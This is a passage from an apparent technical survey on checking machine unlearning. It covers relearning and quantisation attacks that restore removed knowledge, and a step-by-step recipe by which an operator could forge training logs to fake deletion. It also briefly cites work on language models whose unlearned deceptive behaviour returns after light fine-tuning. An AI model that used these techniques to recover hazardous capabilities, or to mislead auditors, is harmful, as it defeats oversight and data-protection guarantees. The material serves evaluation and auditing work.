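An unlearning claim also requires comparison with a model retrained without the forget set, rather than with the original model. The retrained model might score 0.40 on the biology questions, because it could answer some of them from ordinary textbooks. If the unlearned model scores 0.57 after fine-tuning, that score should be compared with the retrained model's score after the same fine-tuning, which might be well above 0.40.

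A low score after the attack can also be misleading, because unlearning may have ruined the model's general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tuned several unlearned versions of a Llama model and found that some recovered little for this reason. The version unlearned with RMU, which remained usable, recovered 27 percentage points.

The fine-tuning test is useful for closed APIs too. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks raised the biology score at least as much as the best prompt attack did. The same was true on 60 of the 65 when the comparison was with undisclosed prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute. An operator can fine-tune its own model to get a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks might recover, including attacks nobody has found yet.

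### Distance from the original model

A relearning test shows whether an edit holds up against one fine-tuning recipe. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed two measurements for predicting an edit's robustness without running every recipe.

An evaluator can compare the unlearned and original weights in two ways. The first is to measure the distance between them. The methods that failed the relearning test had moved the weights least. The second is to mix the two models' weights in varying proportions, say 30% of one and 70% of the other, and check whether accuracy drops for any mixture. Accuracy collapsed for some mixtures of the original and retrained models, but not for mixtures of the original and the model unlearned with SCRUB. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) also tested such mixtures and concluded that most approximate methods produce models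 that work differently from retrained ones.

Siddiqui and colleagues then designed three methods that push the model away from its old weights:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set.
- Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning trains the model so that the halfway point between old and new weights performs badly.

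The first two resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, and the third helped less. Across all the methods, those that resisted relearning best also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

Weight Distortion resembles the certified methods that add noise and then repair the damage, but its noise is far too small to certify unlearning. Under the usual rule for Gaussian noise, a standard deviation of 0.02 can mask a distance of only about 0.002 between two weight vectors at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. An original and a retrained network are normally much further apart.

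Chen and colleagues object that distance doesn't show which weights moved. They added random noise to a language model with 14 billion weights, which moved it 404 units from the original, compared with 443 for FRP. The noisy model's score on questions about dangerous computer security fell only from 0.583 to 0.562, so it had forgotten very little. Fine-tuning on retained data then lowered the score slightly more, so someone who looked only at distance and lack of recovery would have called the model robust.

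One proposed score, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), gives each weight two importance values. The first is the weight's size multiplied by the ratio of its input's strength on the forget set to its input's strength on the retain set. The second uses the inverse ratio. FRAG compares the squared changes in the weights with each list of importance values using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists are proportional. The score is the similarity for the forget set minus the similarity for the retain set.

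Suppose a layer has two weights of size 1. The first weight's input is four times as strong on the forget set as on the retain set, and the second's is four times as strong on the retain set. The importance values are (4, 0.25) for forgetting and (0.25, 4) for retaining. An edit that changes only the first weight has a similarity of 0.998 to the forget values and 0.062 to the retain values, so its FRAG is 0.94. If an edit changes both weights equally, both similarities are 0.75 and its FRAG is 0.

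The score should predict relearning because fine-tuning changes a weight only when that weight receives input. If a weight receives almost no input on the retain set, fine-tuning on that set barely changes it, so an edit to that weight survives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is weaker when the attacker also has the forget set.

Chen and colleagues tested both predictors on 30 unlearned models. They ranked the models by each predictor and by how much extraction strength rose after fine-tuning on the forget and retain sets together. A perfect predictor would have a rank correlation of −1. Distance had −0.36 and FRAG had −0.78. Without the FRP models, which they designed on the same principle as FRAG, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.74. Some of FRAG's success probably comes from telling pruned models apart from models with small changes everywhere, since they say it ranks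 the second group only coarsely.

FRP uses the same importance values to choose which weights to set to zero. It recovered less than the other methods but made the model less useful. Without protection for the retain set, usefulness fell to 0.384, compared with 0.596 for the retrained model. On the 14-billion-weight model, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 79% to 67%.

Both studies measure distance from the original model, whereas a weight-level claim compares the unlearned model with retrained models. A model, like the one with random noise, can be far from the original without resembling a retrained model. For the same reason, neither distance nor FRAG can be converted into an ε. They can help an operator choose which edit to test but can't replace the test.

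### Whether hardened models hold up

Some methods try to make relearning difficult. TAR (tampering attack resistance) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that the attacks fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced TAR, claims that its safeguards hold after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. In Che and colleagues' tests, TAR resisted most attacks, but the model trained with it had a conversation score of 0.12, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Siddiqui and colleagues applied TAR to image classifiers already unlearned with another method, and it added no resistance.

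Other hardened models resist fine-tuning only a little longer. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained language models to stop behaving deceptively. One hardened version behaved deceptively in about 3% of cases after an attacker fine-tuned it on ten examples, but in 88% after 25. Yan and colleagues found that somewhat more than 100 steps of relearning could undo NPO's forgetting of a set of news articles. Their method, PRISM, trains the model to keep forgetting even when its weights change slightly in the worst direction.

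Comparisons between such methods are fair only if the models have forgotten equally well before the attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compared versions with almost identical accuracy on the forget set, and its hardened version still recovered less of the forgotten material after the attack.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) measures a model's resistance to relearning by summing its error on the forget set at every step of relearning. Suppose an unlearned model's errors are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which total 0.8, and a retrained model's are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which total 1.5. The sum is convenient for the relearning test because it covers the whole course of relearning, not only the end.

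The weight-level standard requires an unlearned model to match the retrained one, so relearning too slowly is also a failure. If the retrained model's total is 1.5, a model with a total of 6 is as easy to tell apart from it as one with 0.8. Tran and Woo nevertheless recommend delaying relearning as long as possible, and Siddiqui and colleagues count only faster relearning as a failure. Their approach makes sense for dangerous knowledge, which nobody wants the model to relearn.

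*DETER* (2026) goes further in that direction by suppressing a subject during pretraining instead of only filtering out texts about it. Its experiments used medical knowledge and models with up to a billion weights. The resulting models were substantially harder to teach the subject than filtered ones. Retraining would produce a filtered model, so a model that resists learning the subject much more strongly doesn't match the retrained one.

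Relearning speed can also change without any change in what a model knows. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, took the filtered and unfiltered models from O'Brien and colleagues' study and rescaled some of the weights in ways that cancel out, as when (1, 2) becomes (4, 0.5) in the f(x) = a·b·x example. This left every answer the same, but the rescaled filtered model relearned nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model instead made it relearn more slowly than the filtered one. These results show that an attacker may be able to undo slow relearning before starting to train. The attacks were short and used three random seeds, so filtering might still slow some attackers.

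A relearning gap therefore shows that a weight-level claim is false, but not why the models differ. The unlearned model may still contain traces of the patient's records, or its weights may just be scaled in a way that makes them train faster. The clinic can check which by rescaling both groups to a common form, for instance with a = b in the toy model, and repeating the test.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that its edits don't survive fine-tuning of all the weights, but that adding the same changes to the weights again afterwards preserved much of the effect. A provider that keeps the weights and offers fine-tuning could do this after each customer's job. A publisher of open weights would have to rely on downloaders to do it, and they have no reason to.

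### Rounding the weights

People who run a model on their own machines often quantise it, which rounds the weights and can undo an unlearning edit without any training. With four bits, each weight can take only 16 values. If these are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.312 to 0.338, both versions round to 0.3, and that part of the edit disappears.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that rounding a model's weights restores "forgotten" knowledge. It suggested unlearning with a larger step size and concentrating the changes on the weights that matter most. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reported that, on a benchmark of news articles, unlearned models kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54% after rounding to four bits.

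Those percentages compare the unlearned model with the original, so they don't show how much a retrained model would know. In its test, the clinic should round both groups before comparing them. Rounding by a fixed rule is post-processing, so a valid weight-level guarantee still holds at every precision.

Siddiqui and colleagues didn't find this problem in their image classifiers. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures stayed the same until they rounded the weights to around eight bits, at which point the models stopped working. They suspect that larger models are more vulnerable because unlearning changes each weight by less.

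### Reading the weights directly

Inspecting a model's weights can reveal information that fine-tuning does not. Rosati and colleagues give an example of a model with a single weight, which is also its prediction. The weight starts at 0, and the model trains on one sensitive example labeled +1 or −1, then on others all labeled 0. With a step size of 0.5, the sensitive example moves the weight to +0.5 or −0.5, and each later example halves it, leaving about +0.001 or −0.001 after nine. A model retrained without the sensitive example has a weight of exactly 0.

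If the label was +1 and an attacker fine-tunes both models on it for ten steps with a step size of 0.1, the models predict 0.652 and 0.651. The relearning test shows almost no difference between them, but anyone can read the label from the sign of the released weight.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model. Researchers edited a memorised secret out of a test model, and fifty steps of fine-tuning on related text didn't bring it back. But a probe of the model's internal numbers still detected the memorisation perfectly. Training on the secret itself restored it within one to three steps, though this result would need a control, since a model that had never seen the secret might also learn it quickly.

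The easiest check is often to count the zeros in the weights. By default, FRP sets 3% of the weights in certain layers to exactly zero, which ordinary training almost never does, so anyone with the weights can recognise an FRP model. FRP did best in Chen and colleagues' relearning tests, but these zeros make it fail the weight-level standard for any useful ε, even if they reveal nothing about the forget set except that someone removed something. An operator can look for such signs by calculating simple statistics for each layer, such as the number of zeros and the average and largest weights, and comparing them with those of several retrained models.

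People can also use released weights to infer what an operator has removed. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the class an image classifier had forgotten, without access to the original model. In one attack, they kept the released model's early layers, trained new last layers on small sets of images, and compared these with the released last layer. In another, which needed no images, they searched for an artificial input that the model would assign to each class in turn, then looked for the class where the model's output probabilities were unusual. They report that the attacks worked against five unlearning algorithms on four image datasets.

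This is a real leak, but it doesn't show that unlearning failed, because Zheng and colleagues' derivation assumes that the attacked model was retrained perfectly without the class. If such a model still has an output for airplanes, that output never learned to recognise anything, and its weights may show this. Removing the output before publishing would help, whether the operator unlearned or retrained.

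### Relearning a class without any pictures

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, combine inspection with fine-tuning. Their test needs only the released image classifier and the name of the forgotten class:

1. It draws random lists of numbers to stand in for the features that the last layer receives.
2. It runs these through the last layer. The lists that the model assigns most confidently to a remaining class keep that label.
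3. It relabels the least confident ones as the forgotten class, because they lie close to the boundaries between classes.
4. It trains only the last layer on these lists, then checks whether the model recognises real pictures of the forgotten class.

Leaving aside a small approximation error, the first training step already favours the forgotten class if the average of the relabelled random lists points in roughly the same direction as the average of the class's real features. The random lists don't need to look like features of real airplanes.

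After several recent unlearning methods, the removed class was highly recoverable in this way, on three image datasets and three types of network. But Dehghani and colleagues also ran the test on a matched model retrained without the class, and only some of the unlearned models recovered more than it did. A network that has learned to separate dogs from trucks may have features that also separate airplanes, even if it has never seen one, so only recovery beyond the retrained model's counts against an unlearning method.

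The clinic can't use this test to check whether its classifier has forgotten a single patient, because the test relies on a class with its own output. That check still requires many retrained models and fine-tuning on real records.

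## Proving the claim to a regulator, a court or the person concerned

When the clinic says it has unlearned a patient's records, the patient, a regulator or a judge knows only what the clinic shows them. The clinic could hand over the new weights, or a log of the training run that lists the records used at each step, but neither proves that the patient's records were left out of that run.

### Forging a training log

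Different datasets can produce the same model. If two patients have identical records, a clinic gets the same weights by training on either one, and nobody can tell from the weights whose record it used. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that a dishonest operator can exploit this even when no two records are alike.

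Jia and colleagues proposed a kind of log for proving who trained a model. It contains the weights saved during training, the batch of records behind each update, and the settings. To check an entry, a verifier loads the saved weights, repeats the update with the listed batch and measures the distance to the next saved weights. The verifier has to tolerate a small distance, because different processors round numbers differently. If a log passes this check and never lists the patient who withdrew, it looks like proof that the clinic retrained without her.

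A dishonest clinic can produce such a log without retraining:

1. It takes the log of the original run and finds every update whose batch contained one of her records.
2. For each of these updates, it draws many random batches from the retain set and calculates the weights each would have produced.
3. It picks the batch whose result is closest to the weights it really saved.
4. It writes that batch into the log in place of the original and leaves all the saved weights alone.

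The log now lists only retained records, and the model is still the old one.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which estimates how long patients stay in hospital. The weight is 8, the step size is 0.1, and the next batch contains the withdrawn patient, who stayed 20 days, and someone who stayed 4. Their average is 12, which is 4 above the weight, so the update raises the weight by 0.4. Two retained patients who stayed 10 and 14 days also average 12, so they produce exactly the same update. With 50,000 weights, a replacement batch has to move every weight by nearly the same amount as the original batch did, so the clinic can usually only approximate the original update.

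Large batches help the forger, because an average over 1,000 records varies less from batch to batch than an average over ten. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the best replacement batch produced weights about 10⁻⁶ from the saved ones, not counting hardware error. When they drew replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the distance stayed below 10⁻⁴. They forged a sample of single updates, not a whole log, and call the results initial.

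These logs fail here because they were designed to catch model theft. A thief has to invent an entire training history that leads to the finished model, and small errors add up along the way. An operator who wants to fake unlearning already has the real history and needs to change only a few entries.

Forging doesn't always take less computation than retraining. If the clinic trains for 30 passes with batches of 100, it makes about 3,600 updates, and the patient's four records appear in up to 120 of them. Trying 200 replacement batches for each of those updates would take up to 24,000 gradient calculations, over six times as many as retraining. For a language model whose training run has a million updates and uses a given document once, forging would take 200 calculations, compared with a million for retraining.

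### What the replies show

Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance, almost every dataset is part of a larger one whose log an operator could forge using entirely different records. The proof assumes that the records are independent draws from one distribution, and that the forger can keep collecting new ones and make the batches as large as it likes. The clinic has 12,000 records and can't collect new ones without limit, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

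*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) compared the errors left by existing attacks with those from honestly repeating an update. The forging errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who sets a tight tolerance would catch them, but might miss them after accepting a loose one, perhaps because the operator blames its hardware.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds the share of all possible data that would make suitable replacement records by t^((d−r)/2), where t is the tolerance, d is the number of data dimensions and r is a smaller number that depends on the model and data. If t is 0.01 and d − r is 20, the bound is 10⁻²⁰, so random sampling would practically never find such a record by accident. The result doesn't cover records engineered for the purpose, which a dishonest operator might use.

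Thudi and colleagues argue not only that logs can be faked, but also that weight-based definitions of unlearning contradict themselves, since the same weights can count as both learned and unlearned. This argument works against a definition that requires only that someone could have obtained the model without the data, but not against the weight-level standard, which compares distributions, because retraining would almost never produce the clinic's old weights.

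The standard compares the unlearned model with what the original training procedure produces on the retained data. Some argue that an operator could change how it draws batches until training on the retained data gave the same distribution of models, but that would be a different training procedure.

The weight-level standard still works as a definition, but an outsider with one model can't confirm that the operator met it, because a single set of weights might have come from either of the distributions that the standard compares. Thudi and colleagues therefore say that an operator can make an auditable claim only about the algorithm it ran, and that even certified methods need someone to check that the operator used them.

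### Auditing the run

To support a claim about its algorithm, the clinic has to fix the choices a forger would exploit before the run starts. An audit of a full retraining could go like this:

1. Before the first training run, the clinic gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of its code and of every record. Any later change to a record would change its fingerprint.
2. After the deletion, it submits fingerprints for the retain set. The auditor checks that exactly four have gone and none are new.
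3. The clinic commits to a secret number, and the auditor then supplies another. Together they determine the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the batches.
4. The clinic trains and saves its weights after every update. The auditor repeats a random selection of updates.
5. The auditor compares the final weights with those of the model in service and inspects what else the clinic has kept.

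Because the seed is settled in step 3, the clinic can't choose a convenient batch afterwards. The auditor also doesn't need to repeat the whole run. If the clinic secretly used the patient's records in 120 of 3,600 updates, an auditor who repeats a random 5% of all the updates has a 99.8% chance of checking at least one of the 120. If the clinic used the records in only four updates, the chance falls to 19%, so an auditor worried about such brief use has to repeat far more of the run.

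A certified method that adds noise needs the same audit, plus a check of its proof. The auditor has to confirm that the proof's assumptions hold, such as a limit on the length of each record, and that the noise was random. If a clinic redrew the noise until it liked the result, it would no longer be running the certified algorithm.

If the clinic adds the noise just before publishing the weights, an auditor who is given the noise to check can subtract it and recover the exact weights, so the guarantee doesn't hold against the auditor. The clinic needs either an auditor it trusts with the patients' data or a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs.

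*zkUnlearner* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to unlearning and tries to make the proofs resistant to forging. In its version of the forging problem, the replacement batch can differ in size from the original. In the hospital-stay example, one retained patient who stayed 12 days would be enough. The paper proposes defences against two known attacks, one in which the operator controls the random sampling and one that swaps a withdrawn record for its nearest neighbour in the same class. A valid proof of a run doesn't show that the clinic deleted the old model, so somebody still has to inspect the clinic's machines.

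### Can output claims avoid the problem?

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that bounds on a model's answers are not open to forging, because they do not depend on a training history that someone could fake.

Being able to check a model through its outputs is an advantage, especially for an auditor who has no access to the company's systems. A regulator could send 1,000 prompts about the patient to the letter-writing model and count how many letters mention her diagnosis.

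But an operator can also cheat on this kind of test by answering from a different model when it recognises the auditor's account, so the auditor should use ordinary accounts and not announce the prompts. The test also requires examples of what the model was supposed to forget. For one patient, those are the records the clinic has just deleted, so the patient or her hospital would have to supply them.

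The more serious limit is that output tests can't detect a copy the operator has kept, such as the old half of Baumhauer and colleagues' paired classifier. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay assume the operator has already deleted the unwanted data from storage, and their proposal addresses only what the model produces. An auditor who has to establish whether the clinic still holds the data, or a model trained on them, needs access that no API provides.

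| Claim | What the auditor needs | What can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| A bound on unwanted answers | Fresh prompts, a grader and ordinary customer accounts | The data may still influence the weights |
| Answers match those of retrained models | The same access, plus several models retrained by someone the auditor trusts | The old model may still be on the server, and untested queries may differ |
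| Weights match, through retraining | Code, fingerprints of the data, the seed, the log, and computers to repeat updates | Hidden copies may exist elsewhere |
| Weights match, through certified noise | The same, plus the proof and evidence about the noise | The same, and any assumption of the proof that the auditor couldn't check |
| Nothing the operator keeps depends on the data | Access to backups, old checkpoints, caches, filters, helper models and customers' fine-tuned copies | The operator may have copies outside the systems it disclosed |

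No calculation can show that nobody copied the old model to another disk, so for the last row the auditor has to rely on access records, interviews and the penalties for lying.

An auditor who gets only the weights can still run relearning tests and look for signs of an edit. These checks may expose a false claim, but passing them doesn't prove the claim is true.

### What the patient can check

The patient has her own records and perhaps an account with the service. She can learn almost nothing from a "high risk" label, and the clinic can't show her the log because it contains other patients' data.

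She can ask for a statement precise enough for an auditor to check, rather than just "We have removed your data from our AI." It would cover whether the clinic retrained or edited the model, which standard the clinic claims to meet and with what ε and δ, who audited the run, which older copies still exist and whether anyone downloaded one.

### Data protection: extraction and queries

The General Data Protection Regulation applies only to personal data, so it matters whether a trained model contains any. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024). For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people whose data the developer used must be insignificant, both directly from the weights and through queries. National authorities decide each case.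 In slides for a 2025 webinar, the EDPB (2025) secretariat says "very unlikely" rather than "insignificant", but a clinic can't convert either phrase into a value of ε.

The assessment has to include all the means that the controller, the organisation responsible for the data, is reasonably likely to use. With a closed API, the clinic holds the weights even if its customers don't. A query-level guarantee would therefore help with the part of the test that covers customers, but not the part that covers the clinic.

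The test also differs from both unlearning standards because it doesn't compare the model with a retrained one. It covers everyone in the training data, whereas the clinic's claim covers one patient. A weight-level guarantee is good evidence about her but no evidence about the other 2,999 patients, whose records may be easy to extract. A model could therefore meet the weight-level standard and still not be anonymous.

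*Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), advises organisations to set up a procedure for documenting both likelihoods. The clinic could report attacks on its weights under one and its query tests under the other.

The opinion addressed anonymity, the use of "legitimate interest" as a legal basis, and the consequences of training a model unlawfully. It doesn't settle what a company must do to a trained model when someone requests erasure, so a clinic that claims its method satisfies Article 17 is interpreting the law, whichever standard it uses.

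California's legislature took a different approach in AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the state's consumer privacy law. Under the amendment, personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. The information is treated as being in the system, but the test for its presence is what the system can output. The amendment doesn't specify whether "capable" means capable in ordinary use, after a determined attack or after fine-tuning. A clinic with a strict filter on its letter model might pass under the first reading and fail under the others.

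### Copyright: lyrics in the weights

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I had to decide whether a language model's parameters can themselves be a copy of a work. GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists, had sued two OpenAI companies over nine German song lyrics. The court found for GEMA on most points (LG München I, 2025, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*). Meese (2025) summarises the judgment in English in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*.

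GEMA's evidence came from the chatbot's outputs. Its lawyers asked simple questions, such as what the words of a given song were, with online search switched off in the custom versions they used. The answers were clearly recognisable as the lyrics. OpenAI didn't dispute that it had trained on them, and the court found the texts too long and complex for the match to be chance. The court didn't need a retrained model as a control, because a model not trained on the lyrics would practically never produce them. The clinic couldn't prove anything about its classifier this way, because "high risk" is a common answer.

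The court concluded from these outputs that the lyrics were in the weights. It compared the stored lyrics to music in an MP3 file, which is a copy even though compression discards some of the sound. The model's ability to generate the lyrics recognisably was enough, without anyone identifying which weights stored a song. German law's exception for text and data mining covers copies made to assemble training data, but the court held that it doesn't cover works memorised in the model.

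LG München I also held that a model can contain a copy even if perceiving the work takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. Its order deals separately with copies inside the model and copies in the chatbot's answers. An output filter could help with the copies in the answers, but on the court's reasoning it wouldn't remove the copy inside the model.

The court asked whether the model contained the lyrics. That question concerns the weights, but it differs from the weight-level standard, which requires the model to resemble one retrained without the data to be forgotten. If OpenAI removed the lyrics found on one website and retrained on data that still contained them from fifty others, the new model would satisfy the standard exactly and might still contain the song. A weight-level claim helps here only if the forget set includes every copy and a model retrained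 without those copies can't reproduce the lyrics.

The judgment is from a court of first instance, and slides by the law professor Achim Förster (2026) listed the appeal as pending in April 2026. According to the slides, legal scholars are split. Hofmann finds the reasoning essentially convincing, while Peukert argues that the parameters don't represent any particular work and so aren't a copy in the technical sense.

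The same court applied the same reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, in a case GEMA brought against the American company Suno. LG München I (2026) prohibited Suno from storing six pieces of music (in one case only the refrain) in Germany as parameters of its model. Suno had used servers in Germany to speed up its service. The order also covers making the works available to the public by offering such a model, which may affect anyone who publishes weights, although Suno offered a hosted service.

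GEMA had entered the original lyrics, a style and a title, and submitted one recording per work. Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the results. The court replied that words and a style don't determine a melody and that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model. For the song "Atemlos durch die Nacht", GEMA had entered the same prompt 176 times, and each prompt produced two recordings. Even if only 1% of recordings had resembled the song, GEMA would have had a 97% chance of getting at least one. A claim that a model rarely reproduces a work is weak protection against a claimant who can repeat a prompt many times and needs only one example.

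The court refused Suno's request for an expert opinion on whether the model had memorised the songs. Suno had offered no other plausible explanation for the recordings, and the court saw it as a legal question whether information spread across parameters is a copy. A company contesting such a finding would therefore do better to bring its own evidence, such as outputs from a model trained without the songs.

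### The English case and the open questions

A week before the ruling against OpenAI, the English High Court reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download, was an "infringing copy" of photographs used to train it. The judge accepted that an intangible object can be an infringing copy, but held that this model wasn't one, because its weights didn't store or reproduce Getty's works. The court later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

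The English and German courts disagree less than the outcomes suggest. Both looked for a copy in the weights, and the German court found one because the model could produce the lyrics. The English court didn't decide what would happen if a claimant proved that a model had memorised a particular photograph.

| Text | What it examines | Closest reading | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 | Extraction from the model, and answers to queries | Both | Guidance that national authorities apply case by case |
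| AB 1008 | What the system is capable of outputting | Output-level, with "capable" undefined | In force |
| GEMA v OpenAI | Works in the weights, and separately in the answers | Weight-level for the model, output-level for the answers | Under appeal |
| GEMA v Suno | The same, for music | The same | First instance |
| Getty v Stability AI | Whether the weights store or reproduce works | Weight-level | Permission to appeal granted |

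None of these texts sets a value for ε or compares a model with a retrained one. A company can use a certified guarantee as evidence, but it would have to explain to the court why a small ε means a particular record or song can't be recovered.

The law is also unsettled on how hard a work can be to recover and still count as copied in the model. The Munich court referred to full access to the parameters, which would cover reading the weights directly. It didn't decide the case of a model that produces nothing recognisable until someone fine-tunes it on other songs by the same writer. If a lyric then returns far sooner than it would in a model that never trained on it, an expert could argue that it was in the weights before the fine-tuning. The defendant could reply that a copy must be perceptible from the model as it stands. The court's comparison with an MP3 file, which needs only a player,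 gives that reply some support.
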